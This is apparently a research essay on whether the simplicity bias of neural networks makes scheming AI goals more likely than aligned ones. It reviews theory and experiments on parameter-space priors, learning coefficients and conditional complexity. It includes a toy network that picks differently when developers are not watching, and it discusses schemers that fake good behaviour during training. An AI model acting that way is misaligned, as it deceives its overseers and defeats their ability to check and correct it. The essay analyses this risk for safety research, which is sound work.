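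Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from the regularising effects of training and not from the random starting network. This seems stronger than the experiment supports, because trained networks can show no effect of their starting scale and still favour the functions that random networks favour. These networks normalise their signals between layers, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant should hardly change the functions that random networks compute. If the prior over functions is the same at every scale, Bayesian sampling predicts no spread across scales. The large spread under slow SGD is then evidence against Bayesian sampling, but the small spread under weight decay is compatible with it.

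Weight decay could still change the slope. If complex functions need larger weights, penalising large weights makes those functions less likely and the slope steeper. In tanh networks, where very large random weights weaken the bias, weight decay might also restore some of it. Das and colleagues measured accuracy rather than the probabilities of functions, so their results don't show the size or direction of any change in slope.

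Higher learning rates and smaller batches make SGD noisier, which could help it move from small regions of parameter space to large ones. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and cross-entropy, the average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 lowered the error to 2.14%. Functions with fewer errors were also simpler in these experiments, so smaller batches probably strengthened the simplicity bias a little. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, however, larger batches gave better results, so noise may strengthen the bias in some settings and weaken it in others.

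Stopping early can bring training closer to random sampling, at least with 16 images. The starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used made SGD stall soon after it fitted the data, and its average accuracy was then close to that of Guess and Check. Early stopping seems to matter less with 10,000 images. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adagrad for 64 more epochs after it had fitted the data, it matched the Bayesian samples about as well as it did without the extra training.

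*The order of learning.* Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. If a simple function already fits the data, training may stop before it reaches more complex ones, which would make the slope steeper. The opposite can happen when a function has a short description but gradients provide little information about how to reach it, as with the parity tasks. Such a function would have a strongly negative t. Both effects are plausible, but these studies do not convert them into bits.

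Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam make probability fall less steeply with description length. Simple functions take up more of parameter space, and an optimiser that adjusts its steps to how strongly each parameter affects the output partly cancels this advantage. They suggest this may explain why such optimisers often generalise worse than SGD. The results of Mingard and colleagues limit how large the effect can be for the most common functions, since how often Adam found each function also correlated well with its Bayesian probability.

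### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict large amounts of text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its own outputs. The relevant prior for reinforcement learning is the probability of reaching a function from the pretrained weights, which may be very different from the probability of drawing that function from random weights.

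In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) studied the functions close to pretrained models by adding small random numbers to all the weights. They tested Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as mathematics. Most of these changes made small models worse, but a substantial share improved large models' performance on a given task, and this share grew with model size. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

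Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. In one experiment they made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the copies that scored best on the training examples, and had them vote on each answer. In most tests, a vote among 50 such copies matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, for the same amount of training computation. The comparison somewhat favours the voting method when PPO and GRPO give only one answer, and Gan and Isola attribute part of the improvement to better-formatted answers.

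Selecting the best 50 out of 5,000 changes takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing a small trained language model from random weights is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. After pretraining, a few bits of selection are enough to find useful behaviour, so something like random sampling is more plausible for later training than for training from scratch.

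Slopes measured on random networks may not apply when training starts from pretrained weights. The simplicity-bias bound requires a map with a short description, but a map that starts from pretrained weights includes those weights, which can take billions of bits to describe. The bound still holds for complexity conditional on the pretrained model. A function that would be very complex from scratch may take only a few bits to describe given that model.

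In a small experiment, Gan and Isola pretrained networks to continue curves. Random changes to the weights produced many different continuations when the training data included many types of curve, but similar ones when it contained only straight lines. The functions near a pretrained model's weights therefore depend on what it learned in pretraining, so a slope for one pretrained model might not hold for another.

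Gan and Isola measured scores on tasks, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning and random guessing would select the same function among those that score equally well. Reinforcement learning also depends on the path training takes, because it can only reward behaviour that the model tries. If the pretrained model rarely produces the behaviour that leads to one function, training may be less likely to find that function than another that would earn the same reward.

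Even networks with the same accuracy can respond differently to later training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained on modular arithmetic using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, to networks sampled from the typical ones that fit the data well. Both generalised perfectly at first. After further training to memorise noisy new data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test questions right, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. So when training has several stages, the final odds can depend on where in parameter space an earlier stage ended, even if the function there was the same.

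## How much parameter space does one bit of program cost?

The slope was close to 1 in experiments on a few small networks, but nobody has proved what it is for the larger networks that developers train. Existing theory allows a slope above 1, in which case each extra bit of program length would more than halve the share of parameter space that implements the program. The constants in the existing proofs can also be far larger than the 10 or 20 bits that might separate two goals.

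### The cost of a function

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, connects two theories: singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in neural networks, and algorithmic information theory, to which Solomonoff's prior belongs. He starts from the cost of picking out a function by its parameters. Let f be a network architecture whose parameters come from a uniform distribution over a finite range, and let w* be one particular setting of them. The cost is

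C(w*, ε, f) = −log₂(share of parameter space that matches w* to tolerance ε)

Another setting matches w* if, for every possible input and label, the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities the two networks assign differ by at most ε. If one setting in 1,024 matches, C is 10 bits. The tolerance ε is needed because the parameters are real numbers, and locating a function exactly could take infinitely many bits. When a network only answers yes or no, a region of settings can give exactly the same answers. In that case ε can be 0, and 2^(−C) is the function's prior probability. The slope a is then the number of bits by which C rises for each extra bit in the function's shortest program.

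Bushnaq uses the cost to limit the errors of a Bayesian predictor. This predictor averages over all parameter settings and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Its error on an example is again the logarithmic loss, so a probability of 1/8 for the correct label counts as 3 bits. After N examples, for any w* and any ε,

expected total error ≤ expected total error of w* + C(w*, ε, f) + Nε

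We can prove this by counting only the settings that match w*. They make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior, and each gives the N correct labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them. The average over the whole prior is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times the probability under w*, and taking logarithms gives the bound. If C is 1,000 bits and the tolerance ε is 0.001, then over 100,000 examples the predictor's total error exceeds that of w* by at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per example.

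The bound holds even if later inputs look nothing like earlier ones, a case the main results of singular learning theory do not cover. But like the prediction theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues, it cannot be used to rank two functions that fit the training data equally well. Under Bayesian sampling, the odds between two such functions depend on the ratio of their prior probabilities.

### Network priors and program priors

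By the padding argument, a uniform prior over long programs gives a function with a K-bit program a share of at least 2^(−K). Bushnaq asks whether a uniform prior over a network's parameters behaves in much the same way. He states two conjectures, in which the programs run on a universal machine with limited time and memory:

- **Conjecture 1.** A predictor that averages over programs does almost as well as any network setting w*. Its extra error is at most C(w*, ε, f), plus the length of a program that simulates the architecture, plus small terms for limited precision.
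- **Conjecture 2.** A predictor that averages over network parameters does almost as well as any program. Its extra error is at most the program's length, plus the cost of making the network simulate the machine, plus Nε.

Conjecture 1 would follow if the number of bits needed to specify a function in parameter space were never much lower than the length of its shortest program. The simplicity-bias bound of Dingle and colleagues is of this kind, but their proof recovers a function by trying every possible parameter setting, which a machine with limited time could not do. Conjecture 2 would follow if the number of bits needed in parameter space were never much higher than the program's length. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing programming languages. Even then, the fixed number of bits needed for simulation could outweigh a difference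 of 10 bits, as with any change of language.

Bushnaq guesses that something like Conjecture 1 is true, because a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision. He thinks Conjecture 2 is false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers every family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random short programs. Many architectures cannot simulate a general-purpose computer.

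Recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate one, and Bushnaq originally expected this to be enough. The proof was harder than that, because a shorter program leaves some of the network's storage unused, and the unused parameters can disturb the computation unless they have suitable values. For example, a large negative constant can switch off a spare neuron, but that constant is then not free to vary. His attempts kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length.

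With a factor of 3, the proof would allow each extra bit of program to halve a function's share of parameter space three times. A 10-bit difference between two functions could then mean odds of 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to 1. However, the factor describes one way of building the network. The same function might have other implementations that take up much more of parameter space, so these attempts don't show that the slope is above 1.

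### A guarantee from small networks

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on the prior probability of functions that a small network can compute. Here, the prior probability is the chance that a random "student" network computes exactly the same function as a narrower "teacher" network of the same depth. Each of the student's parameters takes one of Q values, including 0, with equal probability.

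Take networks with one hidden layer and no additive constants. A student is certain to compute the teacher's function if some of its hidden neurons copy the teacher's and all the others have an outgoing weight of 0. With d₀ inputs, d* hidden neurons in the teacher and d in the student, this fixes d₀ × d* incoming weights and d outgoing ones. Hence

P(teacher's function) ≥ Q^(−(d₀d* + d))

Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no inputs, the student has 100 hidden neurons and each weight has four possible values, or 2 bits. If the teacher has two hidden neurons, the proof fixes 40 + 100 = 140 weights, so the student computes the teacher's function with probability at least 2^(−280). The average function of 20 inputs has a probability of 2^(−1,048,576), because its table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Uniformly random weights can therefore make some functions far more probable than the average.

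A third neuron adds 21 weights, or 42 bits, to the teacher. It lowers the guaranteed probability by a factor of 2^40, to 2^(−320), so each added bit of teacher uses up about one bit of the student's parameter space. The ratio is close to one because a spare neuron in the student is almost unconstrained. Once its outgoing weight is 0, its 20 incoming weights can take any values, like padding in a program.

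The actual slope can still differ from the guaranteed one. The calculation fixes which of the student's neurons copy the teacher's, but any of them could do it. If the teacher's neurons all differ, the student can copy a two-neuron teacher in 100 × 99 ways and a three-neuron teacher in 100 × 99 × 98 ways. Counting these raises both probabilities and narrows the gap between them from 40 bits to about 33. Counting other settings that compute the same functions could change the gap again.

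In deeper networks, the guarantee depends heavily on the architecture. Each student neuron that copies a teacher neuron must have a weight of 0 on every connection from the spare neurons in the layer below. Suppose the student's layers have 1,000 neurons, the teacher's have 10, and each parameter again has 2 bits. Adding a neuron to one of the teacher's middle layers then fixes 1,001 of the student's parameters, or 2,002 bits, but adds only 21 parameters, or 42 bits, to the teacher. That is about 48 bits of parameter space per bit added to the teacher.

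Buzaglo and colleagues also consider networks in which each neuron has an adjustable multiplier, similar to the normalisation that many practical networks use. Setting the multiplier to 0 switches off a spare neuron and lets its other connections take any value. The same extra neuron then adds 44 bits to the teacher and requires 40 bits in the student. This small design change lowers the guaranteed slope from about 48 to about 0.9, which suggests that the real slope could also vary between architectures, though probably by much less.

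All these figures count bits of the teacher's weights, but a program can be far shorter than any network of a given depth that computes the same function. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but a network with one hidden layer needs more neurons to compute it as the number of inputs grows. The guarantee is therefore weak for such functions.

Buzaglo and colleagues use the guarantee to explain why networks found by Guess and Check generalise. The number of training examples needed is roughly the logarithm of 1 over the teacher's probability, divided by the permitted test error. For ResNet18, a standard image network, they calculate that a teacher with about 241,000 parameters would account for a test error of 30% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled pictures, but they cannot confirm that such a teacher exists. The calculation involves hundreds of thousands of bits,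 so it is little help in judging the effect of a difference of 10 bits.

### The learning coefficient

When a network's outputs vary continuously, how much parameter space a function takes up depends on the permitted error. Singular learning theory describes how this volume shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For a smooth enough loss, a theorem that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, take from earlier work gives, for small ε,

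V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c and the multiplicity m have less influence as ε approaches 0. Four losses with two parameters, each between −1 and 1, show how λ works:

| Loss | Parameters with loss below ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of area πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | Strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | Strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
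| w₁²w₂² | Cross of area about 2√ε × ln(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

An ordinary parameter, which raises the loss in proportion to the square of its error, adds 1/2 to λ, while a parameter with no effect adds nothing. If all d parameters are ordinary, λ is d/2, but redundancy in neural networks can make it much smaller. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines a version of λ for the region around a single trained network, and interprets it as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

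If one solution has a learning coefficient lower than another's by Δλ, and c and m are equal, the difference in their volumes is worth

Δλ × log₂(1/ε) bits

With Δλ = 1, the advantage is about 10 bits at ε = 0.001 and 20 bits at ε = 0.000001. A single ordinary parameter contributes half as much, 5 or 10 bits, so Carlsmith's estimate of one parameter per bit can only be a convention. If the solution with the higher λ also has a c 1,000 times larger, this cancels the 10-bit advantage at ε = 0.001.

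The yes-or-no functions in the earlier experiments are an extreme case. If any volume of parameter space computes such a function exactly, that volume remains as the tolerance shrinks to 0, so the function's exponent is 0. The differences in these functions' probabilities, which span more than 100 bits, therefore come entirely from the constant, and a theory of the exponent alone can't explain them.

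Urdshals and colleagues prove a result that suggests which tolerance to use. Imagine sending somebody a data set by first describing a model and then sending the data in a code based on that model. A more precise description of the model takes more bits but makes the data cheaper to send. With n independent examples, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, and the total length exceeds the ideal by

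λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Each unit of λ therefore corresponds to about 10 bits with a thousand examples and 20 bits with a million. The number of bits per parameter depends on the amount of data as well as on the network.

In this code, a model's description length is defined as the logarithm of 1 over its share of parameter space. Urdshals and colleagues deliberately give short codes to the models the architecture already favours. The slope is therefore 1 by construction, as it is in Carlsmith's trivial sense of "simple", and the theorem gives no independent information about the length of the shortest program.

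Their experiments do compare λ with a separate measurement of how much a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a fixed amount. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at various points in training. Models with larger estimates of λ were harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. This is good evidence that λ tracks how much information a model's weights hold. But these compression methods exploit only some kinds of regularity, and a short program might generate weights that they can't compress.

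Another difficulty is that V(ε) is based on average error on the training distribution, so it includes both a schemer and a saint if they have the same low training loss. Bushnaq's cost separates them because it requires a match on every possible input. A revised version of *From SLT to AIT* notes that the cost should therefore be at least −log₂ V(ε), but leaves open how much larger. It is also unknown whether the cost follows a similar law with its own exponent.

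### Volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, not only how it scales. They start from a trained network and move its parameters in a random direction until the predictions change by more than a cutoff. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume. They estimate 1.2 billion bits for a small Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, or roughly 39 bits per parameter, which may be too high.

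The result also depends on the cutoff. Over a wide range, making the cutoff ten times smaller reduced the estimated volume by a factor of about 10^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters. For this model, that is around 51 million bits. A loss without any redundancy has an exponent of n/2, but other researchers measure learning coefficients well below that. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference comes from comparing networks by their predictions instead of their training loss, or from using a Gaussian prior, which limits how much volume a parameter with no effect can add. If every network of the same size had this exponent, differences between networks would again lie entirely in the constant.

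The volume around the language model fell throughout training, as expected if volume reflects what a network has learned. The image network deliberately trained to do badly on held-out pictures had a larger volume than the ordinary network for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new pictures became much worse. Which network looks simpler can therefore depend on when training stops.

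The method misses small differences in bits because the volume depends on distance raised to the power n, the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a 1% error in every distance changes the estimated volume by about 445,000 bits. Detecting a 10-bit difference would require distances accurate to about one part in 4 million. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would measure the outcome of training more directly, but it would need the same precision.

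### Short programs and small weights

Instead of volume, Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies the smallest weights that can compute a function. His networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can use more memory at each step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For such networks, he proves that

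smallest value of (sum of |weight|^p) / δ^p ≈ K / log₂ K

where K is the length of the function's shortest program and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. With p = 2, the sum is the squared weight norm that weight decay penalises. If every non-zero weight is δ or −δ, the left-hand side is simply the number of non-zero weights. By this formula, a function with a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, needs about 52,000 non-zero weights, or one for every 20 bits. Most of this information is in the positions of the weights and not in their values.

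One half of the proof turns a network into a program, which shows that the weights cannot be much smaller than the formula requires:

1. Remove every neuron that has no non-zero incoming weights. If the network has k non-zero weights, at most about k neurons remain.
2. List the non-zero weights. Giving the position of each one takes about log₂ k bits, and all their values together take a number of bits proportional to k.
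3. Add a fixed program that simulates a looped transformer from such a list.

The result is a program of about k × log₂ k bits. It cannot be shorter than K, so k must be at least about K / log₂ K.

The other half turns a program into a network:

1. Write the program's n bits as a pattern of 0s and δs in a square matrix with about n / (log₂ n)² rows. About n / log₂ n non-zero entries are enough to give every n-bit program a pattern of its own.
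2. Add a small circuit that reads the matrix one entry at a time, using one pointer for the row and another for the column.
3. Add a fixed network that simulates a universal machine, decodes the pattern and runs the program.

For very long programs, the reading circuit and the simulator add a negligible number of weights, so the two halves give the same leading term.

Convergence to this limit is extremely slow. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, Musat's choice of matrix requires about 387,000 non-zero entries, over seven times the 52,000 given by the formula. The excess falls below 10% only for programs of more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits. A better construction might reduce the excess, but even a 1% error at 2²⁰ bits would be more than 500 weights, while shortening the program by 10 bits saves less than one weight. A theorem about the limit therefore gives no information about two goals whose descriptions differ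 by tens of bits.

### Why small weights do not give a program prior

Musat shows that weight decay of the right strength would compress the training data nearly as well as possible if training found the global optimum. The right strength depends on the length of the best description, which nobody knows in advance. The result also compares total description lengths, so the function that weight decay selects need not be the one with the highest probability under Solomonoff's prior. And it concerns only the best solution, whereas the slope depends on the probabilities of all solutions.

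One could try to obtain probabilities from the smallest norm by giving each function a weight β^(−N), where N is K / log₂ K and β is some constant above 1. The average number of halvings per bit is then log₂ β / log₂ K, so it falls as functions become more complex. With β at about a million:

| Shortest program | Average halvings per bit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 2.0 |
| 1 million bits | 1.0 |
| 1 billion bits | 0.67 |

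Such a prior would be steeper than Solomonoff's for short programs and shallower for long ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so once an extra bit cuts a function's weight by less than half, the total weight grows without limit. Raising β only makes this start at a longer program length, so, as Musat notes, no choice of β makes the probabilities add up to 1. Limiting network size would keep the total finite, but the most complex functions the network could compute might then have most of the probability.

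Drawing every weight independently from the same distribution doesn't produce the desired prior either. Musat considers what happens as such networks get wider. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to 0. If the expected number stays finite, almost no network ever emits any output.

Almost all of these networks emit nothing because their few non-zero weights rarely connect. A network can emit a symbol only if some internal value has both a non-zero weight that writes to it and a non-zero weight that reads from it. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a billion, the chance that a network ever emits a symbol or halts is at most about 1 in 50,000.

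These results rule out one easy argument that small weights lead to short programs, but other arguments may still work. A network with many non-zero weights can still compute a simple function, as Buzaglo and colleagues' student networks do when most of their neurons are spare. Musat leaves open whether very wide looped networks with many non-zero weights have a sensible prior over programs. For ordinary networks without loops, he cites Mingard and colleagues' experiments as positive evidence.

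One can design a prior with a slope of 1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer that stores a program in adjustable inputs placed before the text and uses its other weights to run the program. Each setting that encodes a program this way gets a probability of 2^(−length of the program), and all other settings get a probability of 0. The paper also introduces a smoother objective for practical use that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find solutions of that kind.

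## Does a bias measured on whole functions apply to goals?

The bound on P(f) applies to the function a network computes, meaning its complete table of outputs, while the simplicity argument for schemers is about the relative simplicity of goals inside the network. A short goal can produce a complicated function, and two different goals can produce the same function. A goal that is 10 bits shorter therefore doesn't necessarily produce a function that is 10 bits simpler, and the measured slopes apply only to functions.

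### Same behaviour, different goals

Suppose that two networks give the same output for every possible input. One has the intended goal, and the other is a schemer that never finds an opportunity worth taking. They compute the same function, so P(f) counts the parameter settings of both and cannot favour either. The prior over functions can separate a schemer from a saint only if their outputs differ somewhere. If both fit the training data, that has to be on inputs outside training. (Under reinforcement learning they could also differ in training, because different outputs can earn the same reward.)

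The prior strongly influences a network's outputs on those other inputs. Mingard and colleagues trained their seven-input networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and they differ only on the remaining 64 inputs. A learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance on those inputs. Networks with ordinary weights did much better when the correct function was simple, and the function they learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. Networks with very large weights typically learned functions that were too complex.

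### What an exception costs

A small example shows how the complexity of functions and goals can come apart. A network chooses between two boxes of coins. Three of its seven inputs give the number of coins in the left box, from 0 to 7, and three give the number in the right box. The seventh input is on when the developers are watching. The developers want the fuller box, or the left one if there is a tie, and they train the network on all 64 inputs in which they are watching. These functions all fit the training data:

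| Function | When watched | When not watched |
|---|---|---|
| f | Takes the fuller box | Takes the fuller box |
| g | Takes the fuller box | Takes the fuller box, except when the left box has 2 coins and the right has 5 |
| h | Takes the fuller box | Always takes the left box |

A program for g can be the program for f plus one exception. Specifying one input out of 128 takes 7 bits, and the instruction to reverse the output there adds a fixed number of bits. If the slope is 1 and we ignore those extra bits, g is 1/128 as probable as f. But there are 64 functions like g, one for each unwatched input, so together they are about half as probable as f.

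The function h differs from f on 28 inputs, yet its description can be just as short. Listing 28 arbitrary inputs out of 64 would take about 60 bits. The rule "if input 7 is off, output 0" takes about 5 bits plus a fixed overhead, with about 3 bits to pick out the input, one for "off" and one for the output.

A schemer that wanted the left box would behave like h. Suppose its goal is 20 bits simpler than the goal of taking the fuller box. At a slope of 1, comparing the goals gives odds of about a million to 1 in favor of the schemer. Comparing the functions gives odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of the saint, if we ignore the fixed cost and assume that h has no shorter program. The schemer's simple goal doesn't shorten its program, because the schemer still has to compare the coins whenever the developers are watching.

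Even a much shorter program for h would not give the schemer a large advantage. The function f is just h with input 7 permanently on, so any program for h becomes a program for f once we add about 3 bits to name that input. With c for the fixed costs,

K(f) ≤ K(h) + 3 + c and K(h) ≤ K(f) + 5 + c

The two functions can therefore differ in complexity by only a few bits plus c, however much the goals differ.

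For an advanced AI, the equivalent change would make a schemer behave everywhere as if it were in training. If a short addition to its program could do this, some well-behaved function would be almost as simple as the schemer's. But the addition might have to be long, because a real model would infer whether it is in training from many clues rather than a single input.

The LZ score can also barely detect differences this small. For a table of 128 entries, the score changes in steps of 3.5 units, or about 2.6 true bits at the average conversion rate. The experiments on random networks therefore provide little evidence about whether an exception that adds few bits to a function's description lowers its probability by the expected amount.

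### Counting only what the goal adds

The example leaves out the detailed world model that Hubinger assumes every advanced model has. Carlsmith, drawing on a 2023 paper by Hubinger and others, argues that a goal's complexity should be measured conditional on that world model. A schemer trained to be honest has to understand honesty to fake it, so it still needs the parameters that represent the concept. It can do without only the extra parameters needed to turn the concept into a goal.

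If W is the world model and G is the goal, then

K(W, G) ≈ K(W) + K(G|W)

When two models share W, their description lengths differ only in K(G|W). Suppose, for illustration, that describing honesty from scratch takes 10,000 bits and describing hydrogen takes 1,000. If W already contains both concepts, making honesty the goal might take 30 bits and making hydrogen the goal 25. The difference falls from 9,000 bits to 5, and at a slope of 1 the odds favoring hydrogen fall from 2⁹⁰⁰⁰:1 to 32:1.

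Conditioning on what a network already contains can also bring the complexity of its function closer to that of its goal. If the coin-choosing network already had a planner and knew what the developers reward, "take the left box" might be enough to specify everything h does. But given the same knowledge, the saint's function would also have a short description, such as "do what the developers reward". So the shortest description of a function need not include the goal of a particular network that computes it.

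### A conditional version of the bound

Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, derive a conditional bound for biology. They consider a map from genetic sequences to shapes, such as the folded structure of an RNA molecule. P(y|x) is the probability of getting shape y after picking a random sequence that produces shape x and changing one of its letters at random. The bound is

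P(y|x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(y|x) − b)

The argument follows the proof of the unconditional bound, except that the program also takes x as input and lists only the shapes that one-letter changes to x's sequences can produce.

A shape is a likely result only if it is simple or resembles x. For example, if x is abb, abbabbabb has a short conditional description, "repeat x three times". Dingle and colleagues estimate K̃(y|x) by compressing x and y together and subtracting the compressed length of x alone. They expect the bound to be useful only for about one change at a time. After many changes the sequence is effectively random, and the unconditional bound applies instead.

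They tested the bound on an RNA structure 40 letters long and a protein structure 20 letters long. With complexity scaled so that the predicted slope was 1 and the predicted offset 0, they found:

| | RNA | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope a | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Fitted offset b | 0 | −2 |
| Correct guesses about which of two shapes is more probable, for shapes that random changes produced | 86% | 79% |
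| The same, for shapes chosen uniformly | 79% | 77% |

Conditioning on x improved the predictions for RNA, where the complexity of y alone predicted the probabilities poorly. It helped little for the protein, probably because the starting structure was very simple.

The odds between pairs of RNA shapes correlated strongly with the difference in conditional complexity (0.91), but they grew more slowly than a slope of 1 predicts. Dingle and colleagues attribute this to simple shapes that lie far below the bound. A slope of 1.1 fitted to the upper edge can therefore overstate the odds for a typical 10-bit difference. Several structures that differed slightly from x, the structure the score was conditioned on, also received a conditional complexity of 0, so the score couldn't detect the smallest differences.

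### Harder biological tests

In a follow-up, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025) tested five more models, using two measures of complexity for one of them. They again scaled complexity so that the predicted slope was about 1. They do not list fitted slopes, but they report how often the data passed three successive tests: whether probability fell as conditional complexity rose, whether the upper edge was roughly a straight line, and whether its slope was statistically consistent with the prediction.

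| Model | Average rank correlation | Average fit of a straight line (R²) | Starting patterns that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian rhythm | −0.47 | 0.69 | 47% |
| Gene regulation (random matrix) | −0.21 | 0.77 | 32% |
| Seal teeth, scored by number of cusps | −0.84 | 0.87 | 84% |
| Seal teeth, scored by surface detail | −0.52 | 0.63 | 51% |
| Self-assembling tiles | −0.60 | 0.69 | 3% |
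| Simplified proteins | −0.75 | 0.78 | 22% |

The last column is the product of the paper's success rates, because each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous test. For teeth, the paper's text gives lower figures of 57% and 34%. The circadian result also depends on weighting. When Dingle and colleagues weighted each pattern by the number of genotypes they found for it, only about 14% passed all three tests.

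Passing the slope test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because sparse data make it hard to reject any slope. For example, 94% of the simplified proteins that reached this test passed it, but their data fell into two clusters with nothing in between, and Dingle and colleagues consider the evidence for a bias weak. The tests support the claim that shapes with low conditional complexity tend to be more probable, but the slope is much less predictable, and Dingle and colleagues say they can predict it less well than the slope of the unconditional bound.

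The gene-regulation model is the most interesting for pretrained networks. It multiplies a 15-bit input by a fixed random matrix, much like the 2018 matrix map, and shows no simplicity bias when the inputs are random. When Dingle and colleagues changed one input bit at a time, a conditional bias still appeared, though the slopes were shallow. They suggest that the matrix contains too much information for the unconditional bound to work, but much less than a completely random map, so similar inputs still tend to give related outputs. A pretrained network also contains a lot of information, and small changes to its weights might show a conditional bias even when results for random weights don't apply to it.

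None of these models is a neural network, and x is the pattern before a mutation, not a world model that two agents share. In the closest equivalent for networks, x would be the function a pretrained model computes and y the function it computes after further training, but these are still whole functions rather than goals.

### Is there an equivalent test in networks?

No published study appears to have tested the conditional bound in neural networks. A test would have to measure, for the same set of functions, how often small changes to a trained model produce each function and how many bits it takes to describe each function given that model. Researchers have made each kind of measurement separately.

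Gan and Isola come closest to measuring the probability, by counting how often small random changes to pretrained weights improve a model's score. But they grouped together all functions that reach the required score and did not measure how complex those functions were.

In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured something close to a conditional description length. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They then looked for the smallest compressed file of each adapter that kept 90% of the improvement from training. The file needs to describe only the change, because the pretrained model is available when the file is decoded.

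For one set of mathematics problems, this took 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 on a closely related model specialised for mathematics. The ranking of data sets also varied between models. Training on financial tagging needed the smallest file for six of seven pretrained models, but on Qwen2.5-7B mathematics needed a smaller one. If goals behave similarly, the choice of pretrained model could affect which of two goals takes fewer bits to add.

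These file sizes are only upper limits on the conditional description length, and they can be very loose. An adapter of the kind David and colleagues used has about 40 million values for Qwen2.5-7B, so 0.41 bits per value comes to about 16 million bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, though a full description also needs the fixed recipe for turning them into changes to the weights. Much of the skill was already there, since the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% in David and colleagues' tests. Both results concern skills rather than goals, and neither group measured how probable the changes are.

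Qualitative evidence also suggests that the starting model influences behaviour outside the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied models that become misaligned in many situations after training on narrow data. The models' internal activity on the test questions before this training could predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. We would expect this result if a conditional prior mattered, but it does not give a slope.

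### What if there is no separate goal?

Conditional complexity can be applied to a goal only if some part of the network can be identified as the goal. A chess program with an explicit formula for scoring positions has such a part, and replacing the formula changes what the program plays for. Carlsmith doubts that the goals of neural networks are always this "clean". In a "messy" network, the same weights might contribute to knowledge, planning and motivation, and what looks like a goal might be the combined effect of many separate tendencies. The goal would then have no definite description length.

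Comparing a schemer with a saint doesn't require their motivations to be separable parts of the model, because the conditional complexity K(M|W) is defined for a whole model M. The formula for the odds therefore still applies. The argument for schemers still has a problem, though, because the difference in complexity now includes any extra machinery that a schemer needs, so a simpler goal doesn't guarantee a simpler model.

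Carlsmith suggests setting aside the idea of a goal slot and asking how many parameters it takes to make an existing concept guide behaviour. Some concepts may be easier to repurpose than others, and the easiest one available to a schemer may be easier than any available to a saint. The simplicity argument still applies in this form, but Carlsmith thinks the size of the schemer's advantage becomes even harder to estimate.

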